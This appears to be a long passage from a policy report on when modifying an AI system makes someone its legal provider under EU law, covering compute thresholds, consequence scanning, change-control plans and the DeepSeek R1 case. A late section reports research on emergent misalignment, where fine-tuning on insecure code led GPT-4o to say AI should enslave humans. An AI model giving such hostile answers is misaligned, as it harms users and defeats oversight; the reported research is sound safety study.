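Article 25 determines who bears the duties. As datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains, an outsider can become a provider in three ways:

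- by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system;
- by changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The company with the shortlist tool becomes a provider by changing the chat system's purpose. It did not alter the underlying model, and the system was not originally high-risk.

The law then treats the modified system as new, and the new provider must carry out a conformity assessment even if it never passes the system on to anyone else. This assessment can be smaller than the first. According to CERRE, EU guidance on product law lets a modifier skip repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

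The original provider stops being responsible for the modified system but must help the new provider with information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, with the same maximum as for providers of general-purpose models. CERRE points out that a neighbouring provision requires component suppliers to assist the maker of a high-risk system and contains no similar exemption. A chatbot company that forbids high-risk uses might therefore still have to help a customer who ignored the ban.

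### The same idea in other product law

The AI Act's drafters took the concept from general EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 notice on how to apply that law, sets three conditions, listed by CERRE, for treating a modified product as new. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also alter the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. Finally, someone must make the modified product available or put it into service. A workshop that fits a much more powerful motor to a saw and sells it would probably meet all three conditions, while one that replaces a worn blade would not. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they leave the product's compliance unaffected. A new machinery regulation will make a similar definition law from January 2027.

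The *Blue Guide* requires a new or greater hazard, but under the AI Act a change of purpose is enough by itself. An employer that moves an accurate and fair system from recruitment to promotions has made a substantial modification even if nobody is worse off, unless the provider planned for the change. So this part of the standard also relies on a proxy, using a change of purpose to stand for a change in risk. The proxy is sensible because the provider has tested the system only for the old purpose, but it can be over-inclusive, like Schauer's ban on dogs.

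The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products from baby monitors to computer programs, defines substantial modification with the same structure as the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as described by Linklaters, whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. CERRE reports that the draft included several questions for companies to answer about software updates, including whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a risk already on record. The draft also gave examples of updates that would and would not count as substantial modifications.

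The final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, contains 67 practical examples on this and other topics, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had raised concerns about the draft in April, said the revisions reduced the risk that routine security fixes would trigger disproportionate burdens. This is fair evidence that regulators can make a standard more predictable without setting a numerical threshold. But the praise comes from companies that the standard would burden, and it is weak evidence that the guidance catches dangerous changes. The guidance is also not binding, and its examples have not been tested in a dispute because the Act's main duties do not start until 11 December 2027.

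### Liability for damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will use a similar test to help decide who pays when a modified product hurts someone. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

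The directive adopts the meaning of "substantial" from product safety law where that law sets one. Otherwise it uses a test close to the *Blue Guide*'s, which requires both an unforeseen change to performance, purpose or type and a new, different or greater hazard. Modifiers have a defence if the defect lay in a part that their change did not affect. People who develop or supply free and open-source software outside commercial activity are exempt, which should protect many hobbyists who publish fine-tuned models.

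The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A patient injured by a badly modified medical system could rely on it. A job applicant rejected by a badly modified screening system would usually need another law, such as one against discrimination. Courts will decide whether a change was substantial only after the damage has happened, which is too late for a modifier who wants to know beforehand. But an injured person can bring a claim even if no regulator has noticed the modification.

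Colorado's 2024 AI law used a narrower test. It extended developers' duties to anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification", defined as a deliberate change that creates a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Only the change had to be deliberate, so a company could not excuse itself by showing that it never meant to discriminate. Because the definition names a single harm, modifiers know what to measure, but it covers no other harms. Governor Jared Polis called for revisions when he signed the law, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start, so the definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as evidence about enforcement.

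### One recruitment system, changed in several ways

CERRE applies the AI Act's test to a retailer that buys a system to screen job applications. The system's conformity assessment covers a single purpose, ranking candidates against a set profile for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer's human resources department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The department gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the assessment provided for them all.

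In that case, the retailer would clearly become the provider and carry out a new assessment with the vendor's help. Promotion is a separate use on the Act's list, and the new data and the video feature could each change how accurate and fair the system is. When CERRE's paper varies the example so that only one thing changes at a time, the standard gives much less certain answers.

Suppose the retailer uses the system only for outside applicants, with the same data and functions, but for every job it advertises. Read literally, the definition suggests that this is a substantial modification, because the assessment covered shop jobs and the retailer now uses the system to choose accountants. The Act's list suggests that it is not, because recruitment is a single listed use and the retailer is still recruiting. CERRE presumes that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, but calls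 expansion within one use ambiguous and asks for guidance. The literal reading seems stronger where the assessment named the jobs, since a system that ranks shop assistants well may rank accountants badly. The Commission has not yet settled the question.

Whether routine retraining counts as a substantial change can be clear or unclear, depending on what the provider wrote in its assessment. The department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. If the provider described this retraining in the assessment, and the shift stays within the limits it set, the change is not substantial. If the assessment doesn't mention retraining, the answer depends on whether the shift affects compliance. The department can discover that only by testing the retrained model, whereas an engineer can calculate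 a run's compute in advance with one multiplication. Two runs of the same size could get different answers because one year's applicants differed from another's.

The department could also use the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion in a candidate's score and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. This case is unclear too. The vendor supplied the settings, so it presumably expected customers to use them, which suggests that the change is not substantial. That argument is weaker if the vendor assessed only the default settings. For instance, a customer who gave unbroken employment a high weight might put women returning from maternity leave at a disadvantage that nobody had assessed.

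Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version that significantly changes the accuracy of its predictions. For CERRE, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an upgrade. If it did not, this variant comes closest to being clearly substantial, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. Better average accuracy would not rule out a substantial change, since a model can improve overall and get worse for one group. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider and has to do any reassessment, even if another company trained the new model and the vendor used no training compute of its own.

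Much therefore depends on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice. Assessing a broad range of uses and settings takes the provider more work at the start but saves its customers work later. If the assessment is narrow, the burden falls on whoever makes the change. Some providers will go further and declare planned changes in advance.

### Systems with nothing to compare against

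The comparison does not work without a conformity assessment, and general-purpose chat systems usually have none. CERRE gives an example of an employer that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. People in human resources still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. At some point the employer has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and become a provider, but the Act does not say where that point is.

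The same problem arises when university teachers have an assistant draft exam questions and sample answers but mark students' work themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers and universities into providers, while a high one would let an employer leave most of the judgement to the software as long as a person wrote down the final ranking.

Tools that let an assistant plan and act on its own make this harder. The assistant might start sorting job applicants as one step in a larger task, though nobody at the company chose to use it for recruitment. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this situation because the article assumes that somebody deliberately changed the assistant's purpose.

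Risk can also arise when systems that each pass the test interact. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score when advising on the dose of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set ward alarm thresholds, tighter for high-risk patients and looser for the rest. The provider of the scoring system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

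However, the scores now mean something slightly different. A ward system that its own provider has not changed may set looser alarm thresholds for a patient whom the old version would have rated high-risk. The Act's test does not cover this because it examines one system at a time. A compute limit would not cover it either, since a recalibration takes very little training. An effect test could cover it by examining the connected systems as a group, though someone would then have to be responsible for that testing.

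### Making the standard predictable

CERRE's summary of its work on the subject, *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), warns that uncertainty about when a modification is substantial can deter investment in fields such as healthcare and education. It recommends that the AI Office publish practical criteria and examples.

The criteria in CERRE's paper concern what a change does to the system. They include whether it adds functions that create new or greater risks, and whether it significantly affects the system's performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability (how far people can understand its results). CERRE would support these criteria with numerical performance thresholds where feasible, as long as the thresholds did not favour one technology over another.

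The paper also proposes a typology that sorts changes by where in the system they occur:

| Layer | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, further training on human feedback, distillation, new types of input |
| System | Outside tools, new data sources, revised standing instructions |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters, different safety thresholds |
| Organisation | New oversight arrangements, transfers of control or monitoring duties |

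The typology would help engineers remember to check the filters and the oversight arrangements as well as the model, which is useful because most of these changes involve no training. It would not be enough on its own to determine whether a change is substantial.

Lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial would probably help modifiers most. EU guidance on medical devices already gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, together with a decision flowchart. If the AI Office listed routine retraining on the same kind of data as non-substantial, thousands of employers could stop wondering whether it counts. By Kaplow's reasoning, common changes like this are the most worth settling in advance. CERRE wants engineers as well as lawyers to be able to use the guidance, and it accepts that unusual changes would still need case-by-case judgement.

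The interests of CERRE's members matter most to the question of how many changes to exempt. CERRE argues that routine changes should generally stay outside the regime, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of new duties. That exemption would suit the large technology companies among its members, but the worry is reasonable, since a vendor facing a reassessment after every correction would have a reason to make fewer. CERRE also suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, a safeguard its members may like less.

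### The new timetable and the missing guidelines

No official list exists yet. The European Commission said in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* that it would develop guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, but as of early December it appears not to have published them. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released in May, deal only with whether a system is high-risk. They help a company decide whether it has a baseline, but not whether a later change departs from it.

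The delay matters less than it would have under the Act's original timetable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the retailer in CERRE's example would not have to do a new assessment under the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension, because the dates no longer depend on whether technical standards are ready.

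The amendment also makes the standard more important for systems already in use. High-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. The Act's original recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor can keep selling new copies of an old system under this exemption if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

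The test therefore determines whether the high-risk duties apply at all to a private employer's older system. An employer that bought a biased screening system in 2026 could keep using it unchanged without triggering those duties, although discrimination law would still apply. Retraining the system to reduce the bias could make the employer a provider, subject to the full set of duties.

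## The case for combining a measurable line with a test of effect

The retailer that retrains its screening system cannot be sure whether it needs a new assessment until it has tested the retrained system. With a compute threshold, it would know at once, but the answer would be the same whether or not the retrained system treated women unfairly. Several lawyers and regulators therefore want to combine a number with a judgement, using the number to settle ordinary cases with little effort and having somebody examine the rest. Their proposals differ mainly in who must make the judgement and what a firm may do before then.

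### The number as a presumption

A presumption is a conclusion that officials draw from a simple fact unless somebody shows it is wrong. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut this presumption.

A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the European Commission even if the model scores far below the leading models, but it can attach arguments against the presumption to the notification. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the company and expects actual or forecast benchmark results. It strongly advises adding other facts relevant to the model's ability, such as the number of parameters, how the company chose the training data and which tools it expects the model to use. The arguments must "manifestly"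 call the presumption into question, and the Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold.

A company cannot rebut the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This position is sensible because the law also has to deal with modifiers, who may be able to train the refusals out.

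The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the company a draft of the decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission has to show that a model carries systemic risk. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider's duties begin only when the Commission notifies it. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons. Whichever side wants to depart from the threshold therefore has to produce the evidence. This seems fair to the Commission above the threshold, where the company that must make the case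 also holds the test results and training records. It is harder on the Commission below the threshold, where the company still holds that evidence.

The presumption will become less reliable over time, because the Commission understands "most advanced" as a moving level while the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stays fixed until the Commission adjusts it. As the leading models improve, more companies will exceed the threshold with models that are far from the most advanced, and more of them will have good arguments for an exception. Hacker and Holweg would prefer a roughly fixed level of capability. They point out that if the level moves, GPT-4 could have lost its classification when OpenAI released a successor, although it had become no safer, and that developers tend to give older models less attention. A fixed level would keep the threshold closer to the capability it stands for, but it would also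 leave the strictest duties on models that most of the industry has overtaken.

Hacker and Holweg also suggest a presumption for distilled models, which can inherit much of a larger model's ability with little compute of their own. They would treat a model distilled from one above the threshold as having the same generality and capabilities as the larger model, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

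### What "indicative" means for a modifier

The Commission's threshold of one-third of the original compute looks like another presumption, but its legal status is vaguer. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a law firm's summary of the April 2025 draft, describes a threshold for deciding whether a modifier "should be presumed" to be the provider. The final guidelines call the threshold an "indicative criterion". DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge nevertheless says that a change above the threshold will generally be presumed significant.

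Whether the threshold is a presumption or only an indication would matter to a modifier who used 40% of the original compute and found that the model behaved almost as before. Under a presumption, the modifier has to prove that nothing significant changed, whereas under an indication the Commission has to be satisfied that the change was significant, with the compute as one piece of evidence. The guidelines do not settle this. They include a procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification, but none for contesting provider status.

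A modifier of a systemic-risk model that becomes its provider can use the first procedure, because it also has to notify the Commission. It might argue that its training made the model good at one narrow task and worse at everything else.

In practice, modifiers may settle such questions by talking to officials. According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when discussion is not enough. This approach suits companies with compliance departments in Brussels better than developers working alone.

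A study for the Commission, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways of judging how much a modified model's behaviour has changed. One is to measure the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to the same questions. The other is to use proxies, such as the compute and data that went into the modification. A regulator could combine these by using the proxies to decide at first who is a provider, then letting the modifier rebut that decision with direct measurements. The Commission's science service published the study, which does not represent the Commission's position.

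Lawyers also disagree about who is responsible for a change below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when someone else makes such a change. Hacker and Holweg had already rejected that idea because the original provider will often not know about the change. Orrick sees an exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. For Hacker and Holweg, such branding makes a company a provider whatever it did to the model, but they think a company can easily avoid this by calling its assistant "UnicornGPT" instead of naming it after itself.

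### Compute and consequence scanning

After comparing three approaches, Hacker and Holweg conclude that modifiers should examine the effects of every change, even those far below the threshold.

Under the first option, every fine-tuning run counts as a substantial modification unless thorough tests show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. They think this best fits the AI Act's logic, because even a small run can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. But they reject it because many businesses that adapt models lack the staff and equipment for these tests.

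The second approach, which the Commission takes, treats small changes as insubstantial by default and uses the one-third threshold to find the large ones. Critics concede that it is clear and easy to operate, but they object that the size of a training run is a poor guide to its consequences and that the threshold misses changes made without training. They also point to a recital of the Act that envisages duties for people who modify general-purpose models, which suggests to them that the legislature did not mean to exempt nearly all modifiers.

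Their own proposal, the compute and consequence scanning (CCS) test, keeps the threshold and adds a review of consequences. Unless "extensive evidence to the contrary is produced", a modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third of the original compute, or by making a smaller change that the review shows to carry major risks. They accept that a third may seem high, but argue that the review can deal with what the threshold misses.

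They take the scan from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers use to find weaknesses in products and processes, but they don't set it out as a numbered procedure. In that method, a team lists the ways the product or process could fail. It judges how severe the result of each failure would be, how often the failure would occur and how hard it would be to detect, then deals with the worst first. In a common version, the team scores each factor from one to ten and multiplies the scores. In consequence scanning, the team considers everyone the change could affect, including people who will never use the product.

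In one of Hacker and Holweg's cases, a company fine-tunes a model on text that includes several news reports of misconduct at one organisation. The model picks up a false association and accuses an innocent law professor who works there. A team that thought only about its customers might miss the professor, while a scan of everyone affected should start with the people named in the data. The team might score this failure 8 for severity, 5 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 280 out of a possible 1,000. For a model fine-tuned on machine specifications, the worst failure might score 3, 2 and 4, or 24. These scores are invented, and Hacker and Holweg set no total at which a risk becomes major.

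If the scan raises a concern, they recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. If only the modified model accuses the professor, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

The table applies the CCS test to their main contrasting cases. None of the changes comes near a third of the original compute.

| Change | What the scan would find | Provider of the model? |
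|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | No significant new risk | No |
| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files | Possible release of catastrophic information | Yes, if the risk is major |
| Retrieval from outdated maintenance manuals | Workers could be hurt or killed | No |
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | No major concern | No |
| Fine-tuning on news reports naming individuals | False accusations | Yes |

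Surprisingly, the change involving maintenance manuals could kill a worker but does not make the company a provider, while a change that could defame a professor does. Hacker and Holweg explain that the fault with the manuals is in the choice of documents, not in the model. The tests that the Act requires for general-purpose models would probably miss this fault, since they would often check the system's answers against the same outdated manuals. Hacker and Holweg think the company still has enough reason to keep the manuals current, because a court could order it to compensate an injured worker. For retrieval, they would therefore reserve provider status for truly catastrophic risks.

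That reasoning is sound, but it makes the scan harder to use. A company has to judge how bad the consequences would be, whether the risk comes from the model or the surrounding system, and whether another area of law already deals with it. Engineers can judge the consequences, but a lawyer has to answer the other two questions.

A similar difficulty arises when a change reduces some risks and increases another. Hacker and Holweg say that a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, but also that it is insubstantial if it improves the model on several risks and worsens it on one, provided the improvements matter most for the model's purpose. A hospital whose fine-tuned model gives fewer wrong doses but is ruder to patients could rely on the second statement with some confidence. If the model gave fewer wrong doses but worse advice to patients who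 speak little English, the two statements would lead to different conclusions.

### Plans made before the change

A manufacturer can remove much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows this for high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market, and CERRE notes that the provider must record the planned changes in the technical documentation.

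The provider in effect writes a small rule for its own product. For example, the vendor of a recruitment system could state that it will retrain the system every year on the latest applications and withdraw any version in which the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates widens by more than two percentage points. The vendor can then apply the general standard, whether a change affects compliance, by measuring that gap before releasing each version. This number is a much closer proxy for the harm than a compute threshold because it measures an effect.

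The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with medical devices. Under its predetermined change control plans, the manufacturer's protocol for planned modifications covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update. The manufacturer must also assess the benefits and risks and explain how the protocol controls the risks. The agency expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn a tool for reading heart scans into one for finding tumours.

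An early example is Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to guide people through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer's application included a plan for future modifications. Congress wrote such plans into law nearly three years later.

Europe and the United States differ in who approves the plan. FDA staff review it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a recruitment system assesses itself, so no outsider checks whether two percentage points is a reasonable limit or whether the list of planned changes is too broad. Vendors have a reason to write broad plans, and regulators will not find out how many do so until the high-risk duties start.

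Plans also cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, so they can't cover a technique that nobody had thought of when the plan was written. They suit periodic retraining, which follows much the same course each time. They also suit the original manufacturer, who has an assessment to attach the plan to. A company that downloads a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it has no such assessment.

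### A rule with an anti-avoidance clause

People have long studied tax rules to find ways around them. The American legal scholar David Weisbach (1999) argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* that this changes the usual comparison between rules and standards. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that a legislature need not settle in advance how the law treats rare conduct. Weisbach replies that in tax law rare conduct does not stay rare, because if a rule taxes an unusual transaction too lightly, advisers discover it and sell it until it becomes common.

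The legislature then has to write another rule for that transaction, and advisers study the edges of the new rule. On this account, a system made only of rules grows steadily more complicated because its drafters must provide for every transaction that somebody might invent. A general standard against abuse can stop this process. It lets officials look past the form of a transaction designed to exploit a gap, which makes looking for gaps less profitable, and the rules underneath can stay fairly simple. A US Treasury regulation of 1994 does this for partnerships. It allows officials to recast a transaction if one of its principal purposes is to cut tax substantially in a way inconsistent with the intent of the partnership tax rules.

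Weisbach's argument applies well to limits on training compute. Merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models, uses almost no training compute. If a law counted only training compute, a technique that had interested few people could become the usual way to make a large change. A legislature could respond with a rule about merging and then wait for the next technique, or it could add a clause against methods that people adopt to get around the limit.

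The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts clauses of this kind beside its numerical limits. They cover training methods specifically optimised to evade the thresholds, and the dispersal of chips to avoid monitoring. Both depend on purpose, which is difficult to establish here because avoiding the limits can look the same as saving money. Laboratories have good commercial reasons to train with less compute, and a company that halves its computing bill for a given result also gains room under the cap. A company may also have sound reasons to spread chips over several sites, such as the supply of electricity. The clauses would not cover either company if those were its real reasons.

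The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a test of purpose, but it also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or endanger the treaty's verification. This second restriction depends on the research's effect, so a laboratory could not escape it by proving that it only wanted to save money. However, it is much broader than an anti-avoidance clause and would bring far more research under suspicion.

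Sometimes a more carefully designed compute threshold can serve the same purpose as a test of effect. The Commission's April 2025 draft, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, would also have made a modifier the provider if the modification took the combined compute over 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They approved because this stopped several parties from splitting a model's development to escape the systemic-risk duties. The final guidelines do not include this criterion for modifiers. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The second company has used only 31% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, and the first never reached 10²⁵. Under the draft, the second company would have been the provider of a model with systemic risk.

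An officer could apply the dropped criterion by simple addition, without asking about anyone's motives. But it covers only this one manoeuvre, which illustrates Weisbach's point about rules.

### Whether a firm below the number still knows where it stands

The main objection to all of these combinations is that they take away the certainty a measurable limit provides. Developers value a compute limit because they know the restrictions don't apply below it. If a regulator can also act on the effects of a small change, a developer that has calculated its compute and stayed below the limit still needs legal advice.

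The objection is weakest against an anti-avoidance clause. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer letters to get better replies is not trying to evade the limit, so it can rely on the number. Only firms that arrange their training to get around the limit lose certainty, and those are the firms the clause is meant to deter. However, the clause does not cover a small change made in good faith that turns out to be dangerous.

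The objection is much stronger against the CCS test. Its defenders can reply that the scan is light, but they can't claim that the threshold settles most cases, because it settles only the few cases above it. If 90,000 people were modifying models and one in a thousand exceeded the threshold, it would settle 90 cases, and the other 89,910 people would have to scan. The threshold could settle most cases only if staying below it created a presumption of safety, which Hacker and Holweg reject because of the effects small changes can have.

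So the defence depends on the scan being light. Hacker and Holweg call it a "moderate burden", and they require it in every case, even for a new system prompt. Smaller firms could use a streamlined version with documentation templates and established codes of conduct. If each of those 90,000 modifiers spent half a day on the scan, the total would be about 180 years of work. Two weeks of proper testing each would take about 3,600 years. Half a day seems reasonable to ask of a business about to release a modified model to the public, and many would do something similar anyway.

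A half-day scan, however, can find only the risks that people can foresee by thinking about the change. It would pick up the news reports, the nuclear files and an instruction to produce hate speech, but not a harmful shift in behaviour after training on data that looked harmless. That possibility is one of Hacker and Holweg's reasons for rejecting the Commission's threshold. Only testing could reveal such a shift, and they rejected testing every small change as too burdensome. The scan is worth having for the foreseeable risks, but it would miss these unexpected shifts, which are the strongest argument for having it.

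How much the lost certainty matters also depends on the consequences of getting the scan wrong. For most models these would be modest, since a modifier's duties as provider cover only the change, and Hacker and Holweg would apply the heavy systemic-risk duties only when the change affects systemic risk. They recommend a middle tier as well. Firms making substantial modifications would evaluate risk in proportion to the change, and firms making minor ones would only need to do an internal analysis and record it. But they would also let the same finding decide who counts as a manufacturer under the EU's product liability law, so a firm that misjudged its scan could face claims for compensation in addition to lacking the required paperwork.

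Regulators could restore some of the certainty by promising not to fine a firm that kept an honest record of its scan, even if the scan proved wrong. The AI Act's designation procedure offers more certainty. A provider whose model is below 10²⁵ FLOP has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission tells it otherwise, so it always knows its current duties, though they could change later. Applied to modifiers, this would mean that a small change brought no duties until a regulator had examined it and notified the firm. Firms would much prefer this to the CCS test. It would work tolerably for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can still correct or withdraw when the notice arrives. It would work less well if the modifier has published the weights, because other people will already have copies.

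## Whether training compute measures the change that matters

A compute threshold for modifications works if most changes above it make models more dangerous and most changes below it are harmless. Supporters and critics of thresholds disagree about how well compute separates the two, and researchers can measure much of what they disagree about. On the evidence so far, the compute used to modify a model predicts almost nothing about how the model will behave afterwards. It better predicts what the model will be able to do, but some modifications have produced very large gains with little compute.

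### Small training runs that change how a model behaves

A consequence scan would miss unexpected shifts in behaviour, such as one that Jan Betley and colleagues documented in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a small set of questions that the researchers had selected. In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported rates of up to 50%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

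The training run used very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, one pass over the data would use 3 million tokens. OpenAI has not published how much text it used to train GPT-4o, but for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, such a run would use one five-millionth of the original compute. The European Commission's threshold, one-third of the original compute, is more than a million times higher.

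A lower threshold would not help, because two fine-tuning runs that use nearly the same compute can affect a model very differently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, even though the two datasets were nearly identical and the runs therefore used nearly the same compute.

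The 2026 paper also suggests why so little training is enough. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4%. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a pattern that the original training created, which takes much less compute than creating it. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment.

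*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with the smallest form of LoRA. Researchers still disagree about its cause. The rates depend strongly on which questions researchers ask, so the 20% figure does not mean that an ordinary user would get a hostile answer one time in five.

Emergent misalignment can make a chatbot recommend enslaving humanity, but it does not give the model new skills. A law concerned only with dangerous abilities could reasonably ignore it. The Commission's test covers significant changes in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it might not apply to such a model either, however much compute the change used. The change would still matter to an employer who used the model to answer staff complaints.

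### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-documented modification that greatly increased a model's abilities. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two models on the same tests. On an American mathematics competition for high school students, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%. On the programming contest site Codeforces, V3 did better than 59% of human competitors and R1 did better than 96%. On difficult science questions, the score rose from 59% to 72%. The score on one broad test of general knowledge barely changed, from 88.5% to 90.8%. R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following instructions about format.

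Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's own training at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ before rounding. One-third of that is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Estimates of the compute that DeepSeek added to make R1 vary a great deal:

| Estimate | Added training | Share of V3's training |
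|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main reinforcement learning phase | 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 19% |
| The same, doubled to allow for later phases | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 37% |
| DeepSeek's published chip time | 147,000 hours | 5.5% of the chip time |
| DeepSeek's chip time converted to FLOP | 2.6 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.8% to 3.2% |

Epoch AI made its estimate in early 2025 without knowing DeepSeek's chip time. It inferred from DeepSeek's earlier work how many answers the model generated at each training step, and warned that this could make the result twice as high as it should be. The doubled figure was its deliberately cautious version and would have put the change above one-third, but DeepSeek's later disclosure put it far below that.

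The last row uses assumptions from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Each of the chips, Nvidia H800s, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and reinforcement learning typically runs at 5% to 20% of that speed. Even if DeepSeek's chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 16% of the compute used to train V3.

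At $2 an hour for each chip, DeepSeek's figures come to $294,000, compared with about $5.3 million for V3. These costs cover only the final runs and leave out salaries, failed experiments and DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model.

The one-third threshold would not have applied to DeepSeek, because the Commission exempts a provider's changes to its own model. But DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so another company with the same skills could have made the change and stayed well below the threshold. The change might have exceeded the 10²³ FLOP cap on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty, since the converted estimates range from about a quarter of the cap to just over it.

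Epoch AI argues that most of the difficulty in building R1 lay in having a base model as good as V3, because reinforcement learning works much better when the model can already solve some of the problems. A modifier starting from a weak model would have gained less from the same compute, so R1 does not show that a small run can turn any model into a strong reasoner.

More recent evidence from the leading American companies supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains that this loss is measured before reinforcement learning and compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index of general capability.

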